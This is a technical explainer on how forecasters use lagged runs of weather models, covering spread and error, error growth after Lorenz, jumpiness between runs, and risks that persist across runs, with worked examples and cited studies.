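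At long range, two runs of a real model that have lost all skill typically differ from each other as much as each differs from the truth. The same is true of any two equally good runs whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Errors in short-range runs are usually more strongly correlated, so the typical difference between the runs is smaller than their typical error.

With more than two runs, the squared spread is half the average squared difference between pairs. For the four noon winds of 11, 12, 9 and 8 m/s, the six squared differences average 6.67, and half of that is the familiar 3.33. Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm (1994), in *Predictability experiments with persistence forecasts in a red-noise atmosphere*, set out this algebra along with a second identity:

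average squared error of the runs = squared error of their mean + their variance.

The variance here is calculated by dividing by m instead of m − 1. If the instruments record 9 m/s, the squared errors of the four runs average 3.5, which is the sum of the squared error of their mean (1) and their variance (2.5).

This identity holds on every occasion, and it shows that spread and error are not automatically linked. If the sizes of the individual runs' errors are fixed, a larger spread means a more accurate ensemble mean, because more of the errors cancel. A large spread can indicate a poor ensemble mean only if the squared errors of the individual runs increase by more than the variance does on difficult days, which has to be tested with data.

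### Lorenz and the limits of prediction

Differences between runs are more reliable as a measure of how fast errors grow. Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, realised that a forecasting centre's archive already contained the experiments needed to measure this growth. Earlier researchers had started a model from two similar states and watched the results separate. Today's analysis and yesterday's one-day forecast for today are also two similar states, and the centre has already run the model forward from both. Those runs give a one-day and a two-day forecast for tomorrow.

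Lorenz compared ECMWF forecasts of the height of the 500-millibar pressure surface, roughly 5.5 km up, for the 100 days from 1 December 1980 to 10 March 1981. The forecasts had lead times of up to ten days. For each pair of lead times, he calculated the root-mean-square difference between the two forecasts for the same day, over the whole globe and all 100 days. The smallest difference, 25 m, took about 3.5 days to double. Larger differences grew more slowly and levelled off at about 110 m.

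To estimate the growth of very small errors, Lorenz assumed that a difference E follows

dE/dt = aE − bE².

The first term makes small differences grow exponentially, and the second slows that growth as they approach the limit a/b. The best fit gave a limit of 109.9 m and a doubling time, (ln 2)/a, of 2.40 days. Doubling from 25 to 50 m takes longer because 25 m is already nearly a quarter of the limit.

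The forecasts' actual errors, measured against the analyses, grew about twice as fast as differences of the same size between runs. Lorenz used the two rates as bounds on how far ahead forecasters could predict, the first with the existing model and the second with a perfect one. Correcting the model's average and variability narrowed the gap and shortened the doubling time to 2.16 days. For the Northern Hemisphere alone, where it was winter and observations were more plentiful, the doubling time was 1.85 days, and the actual errors would have had to grow 25 per cent more slowly to match the differences.

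Lorenz concluded from these figures that ten-day forecasts could eventually be as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time, even if one-day forecasts did not improve. Halving the one-day error would add about two more days, roughly the time an error takes to double. Forecasts better than guesswork seemed possible up to nearly two weeks ahead.

The upper bound is reliable only if two runs of the model separate as fast as two real atmospheres would. If a model lacks the small, fast-growing features of real weather, its runs stay together too long and make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Lorenz took this possibility seriously, since estimates of the doubling time had fallen from four or five days with the models of the mid-1960s to three days with a more detailed model in 1969, and correcting the ECMWF model reduced it again. Lorenz also noted that the analyses were biased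 towards earlier forecasts where observations were scarce, and that the data covered only one variable in a single winter.

Magnusson (2026), in *Perspective Paper on Lorenz (1982)*, applies Lorenz's method to recent ECMWF forecasts and uses the same growth equation to discuss machine-learned models. Forecasts have improved substantially since 1982, but considerable errors remain near the surface.

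Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged the two-week limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They adjusted the starting states of GraphCast, a machine-learned model, to minimise its errors in forecasts for 2020. The adjustments reduced errors at ten days by an average of 86 per cent, and some skill lasted beyond a month. Forecasters could not have made these adjustments at the time, because they require knowing the weather that followed. The result shows that far better starting states exist for GraphCast, but it does not establish that small errors grow as fast in the model as in the atmosphere, which Lorenz also had to assume.

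### Spread and error from day to day

A forecaster cannot tell from Lorenz's averages whether tomorrow is harder to predict than usual. The spread between runs can indicate this only if it varies with the forecast error from day to day. The usual test correlates the two over many past forecasts, and the correlations often look disappointingly low.

Even in a perfect ensemble, the correlation between spread and error would be well below 1, as *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts* (2020) points out, because spread predicts only the expected size of an error. On a difficult day the forecast may be right by luck. Suppose that half of all days are easy, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1 m/s, and half are hard, with a standard deviation of 2 m/s. Even if the spread identified every day correctly, its correlation with the absolute error would be only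 0.39. According to *Skill forecasting from ensemble predictions of wind power* (Pinson, Nielsen and colleagues, 2009), the correlation cannot exceed about 0.8 in an idealised model of this kind, however much the spread varies.

The same 0.39 would appear if the easy days were all in summer and the hard days all in winter, and the spread would then be no more informative than the date. Branković, Palmer and colleagues (1990) encountered this problem with real forecasts in *Extended‐range predictions with ECMWF models*. They ran 16 lagged ensembles at different times of year, each with nine 30-day runs started six hours apart over two days. Spread and skill were correlated over the whole hemisphere, but much of the correlation came from the annual cycle in both. They found no clear relation among the winter ensembles alone, though 16 ensembles are too few to rule out a modest one, particularly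 after dividing them by season.

Two of those winter ensembles show why agreement between runs can mislead. In February 1986 the runs stayed close to one another and to the real atmosphere for most of the month. In January the runs also agreed with one another for the first 15 days, but they failed to develop a block that formed over Europe. A block is a persistent high that diverts the usual westerly weather. A forecaster looking only at the spread over the first 15 days would have trusted both ensembles.

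Branković and colleagues then looked for the cause. A newer version of the model also missed the block, although its forecast differed from every run in the original ensemble. When they kept the model's tropics close to the observed state, a ridge of high pressure developed over the Atlantic and Europe, but it was too weak. They concluded that the failure came partly from model errors, particularly in the tropics, and partly from the limits of predictability. All nine runs shared the tropical errors, so these errors did not appear in the spread.

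The forecast that most runs agreed on was not always the best. When Branković and colleagues sorted each winter ensemble into three groups of similar forecasts, one group always beat the ensemble mean at days 11 to 20, but it was not always the largest. In January 1986, one outlying run was much more skilful than the rest at long range, although it was not the newest.

### The size of the region

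*Forecasting forecast skill* (Kalnay and Dalcher, 1987) compared forecasts started from five different analyses of the same moment. Over one month, the agreement between the forecasts predicted their skill very well in each of four regions but poorly for the Northern Hemisphere as a whole. Forecasts are usually excellent in some parts of a hemisphere and poor in others, so averaging over the hemisphere may hide a relation that exists locally. Kalnay and Dalcher suggested repeating the test with lagged runs over longer periods.

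In 1988, Dalcher, Kalnay and Hoffman studied two samples of 100 days each. According to Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm, the 1988 study found that an ensemble of only two runs predicted the skill of individual forecasts well for regions about the size of Europe or North America, which are too small to contain many storms at once. Branković and colleagues did not find the same benefit from smaller regions, but they had far fewer cases, and their forecasts were for much longer ranges, where the model's own errors matter more. Both results may therefore be right for their own lead times.

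Forecasters can apply the same reasoning to individual features of a weather map. ECMWF's *Forecast Error Growth*, a page in the centre's user guide, compares six successive runs' forecasts for midnight on 24 October 2022, with lead times from 156 down to 96 hours. All six had a low near Ireland, a high over central Europe and a trough towards the southern Baltic, but they differed in detail. The oldest predicted gales over southern and north-western France. According to the guide, forecasters at that range could justifiably predict windy, unsettled weather, but not those particular gales. A single number for the whole map would not have distinguished the reliable pattern from the doubtful gales.

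The American forecasting centre went further and issued predictions of forecast skill. *Two Years of Operational Prediction of Forecast Skill at NMC* (Wobus and Kalnay, 1993) describes a system that had run in real time since 1990 and used regression, trained on 60 days of forecasts, to predict the global model's skill. One predictor was the agreement among forecasts from different centres, rather than among lagged runs. Another was how much the forecast weather departed from persistence.

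### Spread in a very simple atmosphere

Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm studied a case simple enough to solve exactly. They modeled the atmosphere as red noise, the first-order autoregressive process with day-to-day factor φ from the discussion of weights. They forecast by persistence, predicting that the latest value will continue unchanged. A lagged ensemble of m runs is then the last m daily values.

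In a simulation of 10,000 forecasts with φ = 0.8 and a lead time of one day, the correlation between the squared spread and the squared error of the ensemble mean was 0.14 for two runs and rose to a maximum of 0.31 for eight. Even with eight runs, the squared spread explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in squared error. The correlation declined at longer lead times, and the number of runs that maximized it increased.

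The size of the spread was also wrong. Persistence forecasts do not change with lead time, so the spread of an ensemble of them does not either. For two runs, the average squared spread is 0.2 times the climatological variance, while the mean squared error of their average grows from 0.46 times that variance at one day ahead to 1.31 times at five days.

The daily noise in this atmosphere always has the same standard deviation, so no day is inherently harder to predict than another. The correlation in the two-run case arises because averaging today's value with yesterday's makes the forecast lag behind the latest change. The larger that change, the larger both the spread and the error of the average. For normally distributed values, this effect alone gives a correlation of 0.14, which matches the simulation. If the forecast is today's value alone, the correlation between the spread and the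 squared error falls to 0.01. With the best possible forecast, φ times today's value, it is exactly zero.

The spread in this example mainly predicts an error that the averaging introduced. Something similar may happen with real models. Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm cite Palmer and Tibaldi, who found that spread was more strongly correlated with the skill of an equally weighted lagged mean than with that of an optimally weighted one. A forecaster should therefore test the spread against the errors of the forecast that users will receive.

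Real forecast errors grow faster in some weather patterns than in others, which is the main reason to expect the spread to be useful. Red noise with persistence forecasts lacks this property. Hoffman and Kalnay's toy atmosphere had it, and there the lagged spread was a good predictor of when errors would grow. Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm also cite a 1991 study by Barker, who used a simplified global model as both forecast and truth. In 120 cases with randomly perturbed ensembles, the correlation between spread and error was 0.35 at one day and 0.58 at twelve days. Modest correlations are therefore normal even without model error, and a low correlation does not by itself make the spread useless.

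### A risk index for a wind farm

Pinson and colleagues examined how large the errors were on days when the ensemble members disagreed, a more practical approach than using the correlation coefficient. They used 300 series of forecasts from the first ten months of 2003 for Tunø Knob, a Danish offshore wind farm with ten turbines and a capacity of 5 MW.

They built a lagged ensemble from ECMWF's unperturbed run and the four before it, started 24 hours apart, and converted each wind forecast into a power forecast. They compared it with two perturbed ensembles, one of 51 members from ECMWF and one of 11 from the American centre NCEP. Their risk index was the standard deviation of the power forecasts, with older runs in the lagged ensemble weighted less. They sorted the index values into five classes of equal size and calculated the average absolute error of the unperturbed forecast, not the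 ensemble mean, in each class.

The table shows the results for the second day ahead. An error of 100 per cent is the average over the whole period.

| Class of disagreement | Lagged ensemble | NCEP ensemble | ECMWF ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 40% | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | 89% | 76% | 71% |
| 3 | 115% | 109% | 114% |
| 4 | 128% | 131% | 137% |
| 5 (most) | 128% | 154% | 151% |

Errors in the highest class were 3.2 times as large as those in the lowest for the lagged ensemble, 5.1 times for NCEP and 5.4 times for ECMWF. The lagged runs clearly separated the most reliable forecasts from the rest, but they were less useful for identifying the worst ones, since the average error was the same in the two highest classes. The number of members cannot fully explain the lagged ensemble's smaller ratio, because NCEP's ratio with 11 members was nearly as large as ECMWF's with 51.

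The median error of the lagged ensemble fell from 102 to 77 per cent between the fourth and fifth classes, while the largest errors grew. This may be because runs disagree widely for different reasons. Sometimes the newest run has corrected a serious mistake in the older ones, and its own error may then be small. On other days the weather pattern is unstable, and the newest run has also failed to predict it.

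Pinson and colleagues also averaged the index and the errors over each 24-hour period, which makes sense because predictability rarely changes from one 15-minute period to the next. The ratio between the highest and lowest classes dropped to about four for the perturbed ensembles but stayed at 3.2 for the lagged one. The lagged ensemble's highest class now had a clearly larger average error than its fourth, 136 per cent against 118. However, each class contained only 60 days, and even in the lowest class one day in ten had an error near or above the overall average.

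Part of this success may come from how turbines respond to wind. In light winds they produce almost no power, so the power forecasts and their errors are all close to zero. In moderate winds, a small change in speed makes a large difference to the power. The power predicted by the newest run would therefore be enough to separate some easy days from hard ones. Pinson and colleagues compared the three ensembles with one another but not with an index based on the newest run alone, so it remains uncertain how much the older runs add.

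### Turning spread into an expected error

Sorting past forecasts into classes also lets a forecaster convert today's spread into an expected error. For one lead time, the forecaster records the spread of the runs and the error of the forecast that users received in each past case. The forecaster then sorts the cases by spread, divides them into bins of equal size, and calculates the typical spread and error in each bin. *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (2026) uses this procedure with 100 cases per bin.

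The calculation should average the squared spreads and then take the square root. Two days with spreads of 1 and 3 m/s have a plain average of 2 m/s but a root-mean-square of 2.24 m/s, and only the root-mean-square is comparable to a root-mean-square error.

These invented results cover 500 past noon forecasts at the example site, each with the newest run at a lead time of 12 hours.

| Bin | Spread of the four runs | Error of the newest run |
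|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| 2 | 0.9 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 3 | 1.3 m/s | 1.7 m/s |
| 4 | 1.8 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 5 | 2.8 m/s | 2.7 m/s |

The spread of 1.83 m/s in the wind example belongs in the fourth bin, so the newest run's 11 m/s has an expected error of about 2.0 m/s. With 100 independent cases per bin, that figure has a standard error of about 7 per cent. A smooth formula like the one for calibrating a normal distribution avoids jumps between bins, and these results fit

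error² = 1.8 + 0.7 × spread².

The constant means that a typical error of about 1.3 m/s would remain even if all four runs agreed exactly. This remaining error includes the errors that the runs share.

In this example the spread nearly doubles from the lowest bin to the second, but the error hardly changes, partly because four runs give a poor estimate of spread. Even for four independent draws from the same normal distribution, the standard deviation would vary by about 40 per cent from one set to another. Some days therefore end up in the highest or lowest bin by chance, which flattens the relation between spread and error. With 50 members the variation would be about 10 per cent.

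The (1 + 1/m) rule for interchangeable members cannot replace these bins because it may not hold for lagged runs. *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* derives a version in which each run has its own weight, but the measured errors in the bins are enough for everyday use.

Instrument errors also contribute to the measured forecast error. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) describes the usual correction, subtracting the variance of the observation error from the mean squared error. With an observation error of 0.5 m/s, the lowest bin's 1.4 m/s would become 1.3 m/s. The same paper warns that a match between average spread and average error is not sufficient evidence of reliability. An ensemble that is too narrow on half the days and too wide on the others can still match on average. Separate bins reveal such failures only if they vary with the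 spread.

The most important check is whether the relation between spread and error holds at a fixed lead time. Suppose the spread is always 1 m/s in 12-hour forecasts and 2 m/s in 48-hour forecasts, with typical errors of 1.5 and 3 m/s. In a table that mixes the two, the error doubles when the spread doubles, yet the spread is the same for good and bad 12-hour forecasts. Mixing seasons, sites, model versions or sets with different numbers of runs can mislead in the same way. If there are too few cases to treat each season separately, the forecaster can divide both spread and error by their normal values for the time of year before sorting the cases.

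Finally, the spread-based estimate should beat a fixed error on new forecasts. In the invented table, a forecaster who ignored the spread would use an error of 1.9 m/s every day. Letting the error vary by bin would improve the average CRPS by only about 1.4 per cent, assuming normally distributed errors. It makes a much larger difference to the estimated chance of a large error. The chance that the newest run is wrong by more than 4 m/s is about 0.4 per cent in the lowest bin and 14 per cent in the highest, whereas the fixed error gives 4 per cent every day.

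## Reading trends, jumps and persistence from run to run

The mean and spread of a lagged ensemble do not depend on the order of its runs. The four runs in the wind example, from oldest to newest, predict 8, 9, 12 and 11 m/s for noon. Shuffling them would leave the mean at 10 m/s and the spread at 1.83 m/s, but a forecaster would probably draw different conclusions from the sequence 12, 8, 11 and 9.

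The actual sequence can be read in several ways. The forecasts have mostly risen, and a straight line fitted to them reaches 13 m/s for the next run, due at 06:00. The jump of 3 m/s may instead be a fluke, and the earlier forecasts of 8 and 9 m/s may be nearer the truth. The rise followed by a fall could also mean that this noon is unusually hard to predict. Finally, only the two latest runs exceed 10 m/s, and the crane operator may wonder whether the risk would be more serious if all four did.

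### Why revisions should be unpredictable

If each run already makes the best use of its information, successive revisions are uncorrelated, for the same reason that the newest run's error is uncorrelated with the latest revision. Suppose that, in past forecasts, a rise of 1 m/s from one run to the next was followed on average by a further rise of 0.3 m/s in the run after that. A forecaster could add the 0.3 m/s at once, and the corrected forecasts would no longer show the pattern. A tendency to reverse could be corrected in the same way.

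ECMWF's *Jumpiness*, a page of advice for forecasters, calls three successive forecasts a trend if both changes are in the same direction and a flip-flop if they are in opposite directions. Each happens about half the time, as expected if revisions are unpredictable. In the wind example, 8, 9, 12 is a trend and 9, 12, 11 is a flip-flop.

Other proportions of trends and flip-flops would help a forecaster decide how to use the runs. If the forecasts were random scatter around a fixed value, the second of any three successive runs would be the highest or lowest two times out of three, so flip-flops would outnumber trends. A forecaster should then average the runs. If each new analysis corrected only part of the previous error, trends would be more common, and extrapolation would help.

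Hewson (2017), in *Forecast Jumpiness*, a set of ECMWF training slides, suggests that extrapolating a trend from run to run could once have had some merit. Older methods of making the analysis responded less to new observations, so a model could take several runs to catch up with them. Hewson thinks extrapolation no longer has merit with 4D-Var, which fits the model's evolution to observations spread over several hours. The slides give no figures for either period.

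Unpredictable revisions need not be small. If the probability of an event is now p, and every later forecast makes the best use of its information, the squared changes in probability from now until the outcome add up on average to

p(1 − p).

For a probability of 30 per cent this is 0.21, whether the forecast changes all at once or in many steps. A forecast that stayed at 30 per cent until the last moment would have gained no information from the later observations.

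### Testing the trend

Forecasters call the habit of extrapolating from run to run "dprog/dt", the rate at which the prognosis changes. Frequent model changes make it hard to test. Hamill (2003), in *Evaluating forecasters' rules of thumb*, avoided this problem by using a "frozen" model, a coarse version of the American medium-range model kept unchanged for 23 years of forecasts.

The test used forecasts of temperature at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up, at selected locations on 2,070 days from January to March. Extrapolating the trend had little value. Hamill also tested whether agreement between recent runs indicates a small error in the newest one, and found that agreement was only slightly informative.

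Even a real tendency might be of little use. If the latest revision had a correlation of 0.2 with the newest run's error, the best possible correction would reduce the typical error by only 2 per cent. Hamill's result does not rule out a useful trend in another season or model, or in a less smooth quantity such as rain. But given that result, anyone who would raise the noon forecast to 13 m/s needs to show that the trend is useful in their case.

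### Measuring jumpiness

To test whether wavering forecasts are less accurate, researchers need a measure that distinguishes wavering from steady change. Richardson (2024), in *Evaluating the consistency of ensemble forecasts*, uses one that works for ensembles as well as single runs. The distance between two ensembles f and g for the same valid time is

d(f, g) = mean|fᵢ − gⱼ| − ½ mean|fᵢ − fⱼ| − ½ mean|gᵢ − gⱼ|,

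where each mean covers all pairs of members. This is the CRPS with a second ensemble in place of the observation. For two single runs it is simply the absolute difference. For a sequence of L forecasts, from oldest to newest, the divergence index is

DI = [Σ d(fₖ, fₖ₊₁) − d(f₁, f_L)] / (L − 1).

The sum totals the changes between neighbouring forecasts, and the second term subtracts the net change from first to last. The table gives the index for the four winds in three orders.

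| Forecasts, oldest first (m/s) | Average change | Divergence index |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 11, 12 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 8, 9, 12, 11 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 9, 12, 8, 11 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

A steady rise scores zero, and so would a single large jump, because only reversals count.

Richardson applied the index to ECMWF forecasts of two large-scale patterns over the Atlantic and Europe, for 361 winter days between 2015 and 2019. For the North Atlantic Oscillation, the pressure contrast that steers much of Europe's winter weather, the average index was 0.42 climatological standard deviations for the unperturbed run, 0.14 for the ensemble mean and 0.01 for the 50-member ensemble. The last figure makes the ensemble look somewhat steadier than it is. If two large, normally distributed ensembles have the same spread and their means differ by 0.3 of that spread, d is only about 0.025 of the spread, because the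 ensembles largely overlap.

The largest jumps in the ensemble occurred at lead times of seven to nine days, whereas jumps in the unperturbed run kept growing with lead time. At very long range, every ensemble resembles the climate, so successive ensembles hardly differ, but two single runs differ as much as two randomly chosen winter days.

### Where jumps come from

Different centres' forecasts seldom waver on the same occasions, but we would expect them to if the atmosphere itself caused jumpiness. Before Hurricane Laura reached Louisiana in August 2020, successive ECMWF ensembles switched between the western and central Gulf coast as the most likely landfall location. The Met Office and American ensembles wavered less.

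Richardson, Cloke and colleagues (2024), in *Jumpiness in Ensemble Forecasts of Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Tracks*, found the same for 139 cases from 2019 to 2021. The cases that wavered most at one centre were generally unexceptional at the others. The Met Office and American ensembles also became less jumpy after upgrades that improved their spread. Richardson and colleagues suggest that jumps come mainly from faults in individual systems or from having too few members, rather than the weather situation.

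A forecast can also seem to flip-flop when something more complicated is happening. Richardson describes forecasts of a block over Scandinavia on 14 December 2018. The ensemble from 5 December predicted the block, the one from 7 December made it unlikely, and the one from 9 December predicted it again. The 7 December ensemble followed the real atmosphere better than the 5 December one until about 11 December, then moved the weather on too quickly. The 5 December ensemble reached roughly the right pattern for 14 December, but through the wrong sequence of weather. A chart for 14 December alone doesn't show this, so the middle forecast looks like a lapse.

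### Jumpiness and error

In *Forecast Inconsistencies*, Zsótér, Buizza and Richardson studied ECMWF and Met Office ensembles from February 2007 to August 2009. Their index divides the average difference between successive maps by the variability within the maps, and they counted a jump when the index exceeded half its typical size. For the ECMWF ensemble in summer, they grouped forecasts of the 500-hPa height over north-western Europe by the number of consecutive alternating jumps, from none to three. The errors differed little between these groups, but grouping the same forecasts by ensemble spread clearly separated large errors from small ones.

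The hurricane study reached a similar result, using the CRPS to measure errors at right angles to the storm's observed track. The table gives the range of correlations at lead times of 72 to 108 hours.

| Ensemble | Latest change and error | Spread and error |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Met Office | 0.22 to 0.42 | 0.38 to 0.47 |
| American (NCEP) | −0.01 to 0.19 | 0.27 to 0.44 |

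Over whole sequences, the divergence index correlated with the average error at between −0.30 and −0.01, so the sequences that wavered most had, if anything, slightly smaller errors. The average change, which includes trends, correlated with the average error at 0.54 to 0.67. This stronger correlation is less useful than it looks, because the average error includes the oldest forecasts. A sequence that starts far from the truth and ends near it must change a lot, but a forecaster only learns afterwards how wrong the early forecasts were.

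Changes between runs are useful when averaged. Richardson and colleagues found that the average distance between successive ensembles roughly equalled the average improvement in CRPS from one to the next. This is the ensemble version of the earlier rule that the squared difference between two efficient runs equals the reduction in squared error. Someone deciding whether to order an evacuation now or wait 12 hours can therefore estimate how much the next forecast is likely to change. In five-day forecasts, the average position moves about 80 to 90 km across the track between runs, compared with an average error of about 175 km for ECMWF.

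A correlation between jumps and forecast errors may not be evidence that some days are harder to predict. ECMWF's page reports that, for temperature at Heathrow in the winter of 2006–07, the correlation between the latest 24-hour change and the forecast error rose with lead time towards 0.5, which seems to favour jumpiness as a warning. But once the runs have lost all skill, the change (x₁ − x₂) and the error (x₁ − y) have a correlation of exactly 0.5, as do the errors of two such runs. If ECMWF kept the signs of the changes and errors, the correlation may only mean that an unskilful run that has jumped upwards is probably too high, which is a reason to temper the forecast.

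### What ECMWF advises

ECMWF tells forecasters not to trust a forecast more because it resembles the previous one, and not to assume that a trend will continue. Hewson adds that they should not go back to the old forecast after a jump. They should judge uncertainty from the ensemble's spread. If the ensemble mean has changed markedly, they can combine the last two or three ensembles, which smooths the change and keeps more of the possible extremes. Another ECMWF guidance page recommends continuing to give extreme outcomes from earlier runs a small probability, even when the latest ensemble no longer contains them.

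Older runs deserve some attention because the newest is not always the most accurate. For surface pressure over northern Europe in 2009–10, a forecast made 12 or 24 hours earlier beat the latest one in about 15 per cent of cases at two days ahead and about 40 per cent at six days. Floods that an earlier run predicted better are easy to find with hindsight. These figures show how often to expect such cases, but they do not help a forecaster recognise one in advance.

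The guidance is less consistent about which single value to issue. It says that always following the latest forecast minimises error in the long run, but a table of forecasting techniques on the same page rates a weighted average of recent forecasts above the latest one alone. Either can be right, as the best weights showed. The table rates following the trend as poor, and replacing an unlikely-looking latest forecast with the previous one as very poor.

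ECMWF recommends damping jumps mainly because customers may otherwise have to cancel expensive precautions and order them again a day later. Its current *Forecaster User Guide*, for the model version introduced in May 2026, still advises against sudden "U-turns". The earlier pair of efficient runs, with typical errors of 1.0 and 1.2 m/s, gives an estimate of how much accuracy damping loses. Issuing their average raises the typical error from 1.0 to about 1.05 m/s.

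If successive revisions are all about equally large, averaging each run with the one before also makes changes in the issued forecast about 30 per cent smaller. But each change includes half of the previous revision, so successive changes have a correlation of 0.5. With normally distributed revisions, trends would outnumber reversals by two to one. Customers could see and exploit this pattern, which the forecaster's averaging had created.

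### Risks that persist

A forecaster may still ask how long a particular danger has been in the forecasts. After discussions with forecasters at Météo-France, Marchal, Bouttier and Nuissier (2025) tested whether knowing this is useful, in *Is considering (in)consistency between runs so useless for weather forecasting?*. They used the AROME ensemble, which has 17 members on a 1.3-km grid and starts at 03, 09, 15 and 21 UTC. All four runs forecast the next day's rainfall, from midnight to midnight, so the newest started three hours before the day began.

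For each rainfall threshold, they counted how many of the three earlier runs had at least one member above it. A count of zero means that any risk in the 21 UTC run is new, and a count of three means that it is long-lived. They compared the forecasts with a combined radar and rain-gauge analysis, using the largest amount within 25 km of each of 164 French stations in both. They chose stations far enough apart that these areas did not overlap. The 362 days from July 2022 to June 2023 gave 59,368 pairs of forecasts and observations.

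The 21 UTC probabilities were reliable on average. But for most thresholds they were too high when the risk was new and too low when it was long-lived, and these errors cancelled out in the average.

Long-lived risks usually have higher probabilities than new ones, so the result might have reflected a general fault in high and low probabilities. Marchal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only probabilities of 15 per cent or less. The latest run still substantially underestimated long-lived risks at every threshold. It overestimated new risks by a smaller amount, and only at some thresholds. The distinction matters most for extreme rain, because new and long-lived risks were about equally common at around 100 mm, while long-lived risks were more common at small amounts.

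They then calibrated the probabilities with logistic regression, testing the formula on each day after fitting it without that day or the five days on either side. A formula that used only the latest run's probability made reliability worse. Adding the number of earlier runs that had shown the risk improved it. For 30 mm of rain, the formula raised a probability of 20 per cent to 30 per cent when all three earlier runs had shown the risk. It lowered the probability when fewer than three had, and reduced it almost to zero when none had.

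Applying that last correction to every new risk could be dangerous. New risks nearly always had low probabilities, so the data contain few cases in which a storm suddenly appeared in most members. Because the formula used the same slope for all four counts and changed only the constant, its correction for those rare cases depends largely on the more common ones.

Results with a radius of 50 km were similar. At single points the method still helped for 10 mm of rain, but there were too few forecasts of 30 mm to judge. The method did not improve discrimination, as measured by the ROC curve. Marchal and colleagues suggest that the regression rescaled the probabilities without changing their order. This cannot fully explain the result, because the formula gives two equal probabilities different values if their counts differ. New risks may already have ranked so low that lowering them further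 made little difference.

### Memory or too few members?

Marchal and colleagues suggest that their result may simply reflect sample size. An ensemble of only 17 members estimates small probabilities poorly, and adding the earlier runs makes the sample larger.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that heavy rain has a true probability of 2 per cent in half of all cases and 15 per cent in the other half, and that all four runs draw their members independently from the correct distribution. When exactly one of the latest run's 17 members predicts heavy rain, the raw probability is 6 per cent. The true probability in such cases averages about 2 per cent if none of the earlier runs showed the risk, and more than 14 per cent if all three did. The latest run would therefore overestimate new risks and underestimate long-lived ones, although nothing about the weather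 had changed between runs.

In this example, pooling all 68 members would solve the problem, because the total number of members above the threshold would contain all the useful information. In the real forecasts, Marchal and colleagues found similar biases in the pooled lagged ensemble. A regression that combined the pooled probability with the count of earlier runs was more reliable than the raw lagged ensemble. But they did not report a regression on the pooled probability alone, so some of the improvement may have come from calibrating that probability rather than from knowing which runs had shown the risk.

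The distribution across runs may matter because members of one run share much of the same analysis and its errors. Four members that predict a flood give a pooled probability of 6 per cent whether they all come from the latest run or one comes from each of four runs. If they all come from the latest run, they may all result from one error in its analysis, which is less likely if they are spread across four runs.

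### Whether the findings conflict

Hamill found little value in the sequence of runs and Marchal and colleagues found some, but they studied different weather, kinds of forecast and patterns. A small set of single-run forecasts from ECMWF's page helps separate these differences. It covers rain of more than 2 mm in 24 hours at Volkel in the Netherlands, from October 2007 to September 2010, with three runs 12 hours apart.

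| Runs predicting rain | Cases | Rain observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 598 | 6% |
| Oldest only | 66 | 15% |
| Middle only | 46 | 22% |
| Newest only | 59 | 36% |
| Oldest and middle | 43 | 30% |
| Oldest and newest | 27 | 44% |
| Middle and newest | 43 | 47% |
| All three | 157 | 74% |

When the newest run predicted rain, it rained in 36 per cent of cases if the forecast was new and in 74 per cent if all three runs agreed. Persistence can therefore be informative for single runs as well as ensembles, which qualifies ECMWF's advice that an unchanged forecast is no more reliable than a changed one. But part of the difference may come from the amount of rain predicted, since the newest run probably predicted more when all three runs were wet. The French study separated these two effects by comparing only low probabilities, but the table does not separate them.

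The table does not support reading a trend into the sequence of runs. When the oldest run was dry and the two newer ones forecast rain, rain fell 47 per cent of the time. When the oldest and newest runs forecast rain but the middle one did not, it fell 44 per cent of the time. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance. The newest run on its own was right more often than the oldest on its own, so a run's age clearly matters, but unequal weights already allow for that.

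A trend and a persistent risk are therefore different kinds of evidence. Extrapolating a trend assumes that the next revision will resemble the last, which a good forecasting system should prevent. Using persistence as evidence assumes only that the latest run has missed something the older ones contain, which is quite likely when the latest is a single run or a small ensemble. We don't know whether persistence would also matter for temperature, because Hamill tested how much the runs disagreed, not whether an event appeared in them repeatedly.

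The French result comes from one model, one country and one year, and a year contains few separate episodes of extreme rain. A larger ensemble would show some risk in nearly every run, so a count based on a single member would become less informative. Météo-France was testing a new way of making AROME's analyses that appeared to make successive runs more consistent, which could change the corrections.

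A centre with an archive can test whether counting the runs that showed an event improves the forecast beyond the pooled probability alone. It can fit one model with only the pooled probability and another that adds the number of runs, then compare the two on storms left out of the fitting. For the crane operator, the event would be a wind above 10 m/s, which two of the four runs predict. Until someone has done this test for the site, the late appearance of that risk is not a good reason to dismiss it.

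## Lagged runs compared with a perturbed ensemble

The crane operator could also check whether a wind above 10 m/s appears in forecasts that all use the latest observations. Many centres produce such forecasts with a perturbed ensemble, running the model dozens of times from slightly different estimates of the atmosphere at the same moment. This takes far more computing than keeping old runs, so a centre needs to know how much the forecasts improve.

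### How a centre perturbs its forecasts

ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) describes a current system with 50 perturbed members and one unperturbed run, which start twice a day and extend to 15 days. The members differ because ECMWF varies the analysis, adds perturbations that it expects to grow quickly, and varies the model's physics.

ECMWF produces 50 versions of the analysis. For each version, it adds random noise to the observations in proportion to their estimated errors and slightly changes the model physics. According to ECMWF's user guide, the versions also differ in soil moisture, sea-surface temperature and sea ice. The versions differ more where accurate observations are scarce, so the differences between them should resemble the errors of a real analysis.

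The 50 analyses are not ready in time for the forecast that needs them. ECMWF therefore uses six-hour forecasts from the previous set and shifts them towards the newest analysis. Member k starts from

xₖ = zₖ + F(a − z̄),

where zₖ is its six-hour forecast, z̄ is the mean of all 50, and a is the newest analysis. The filter F keeps only features with wavelengths longer than about 250 km. The shift centres the large-scale weather pattern on the newest analysis and preserves the differences between members.

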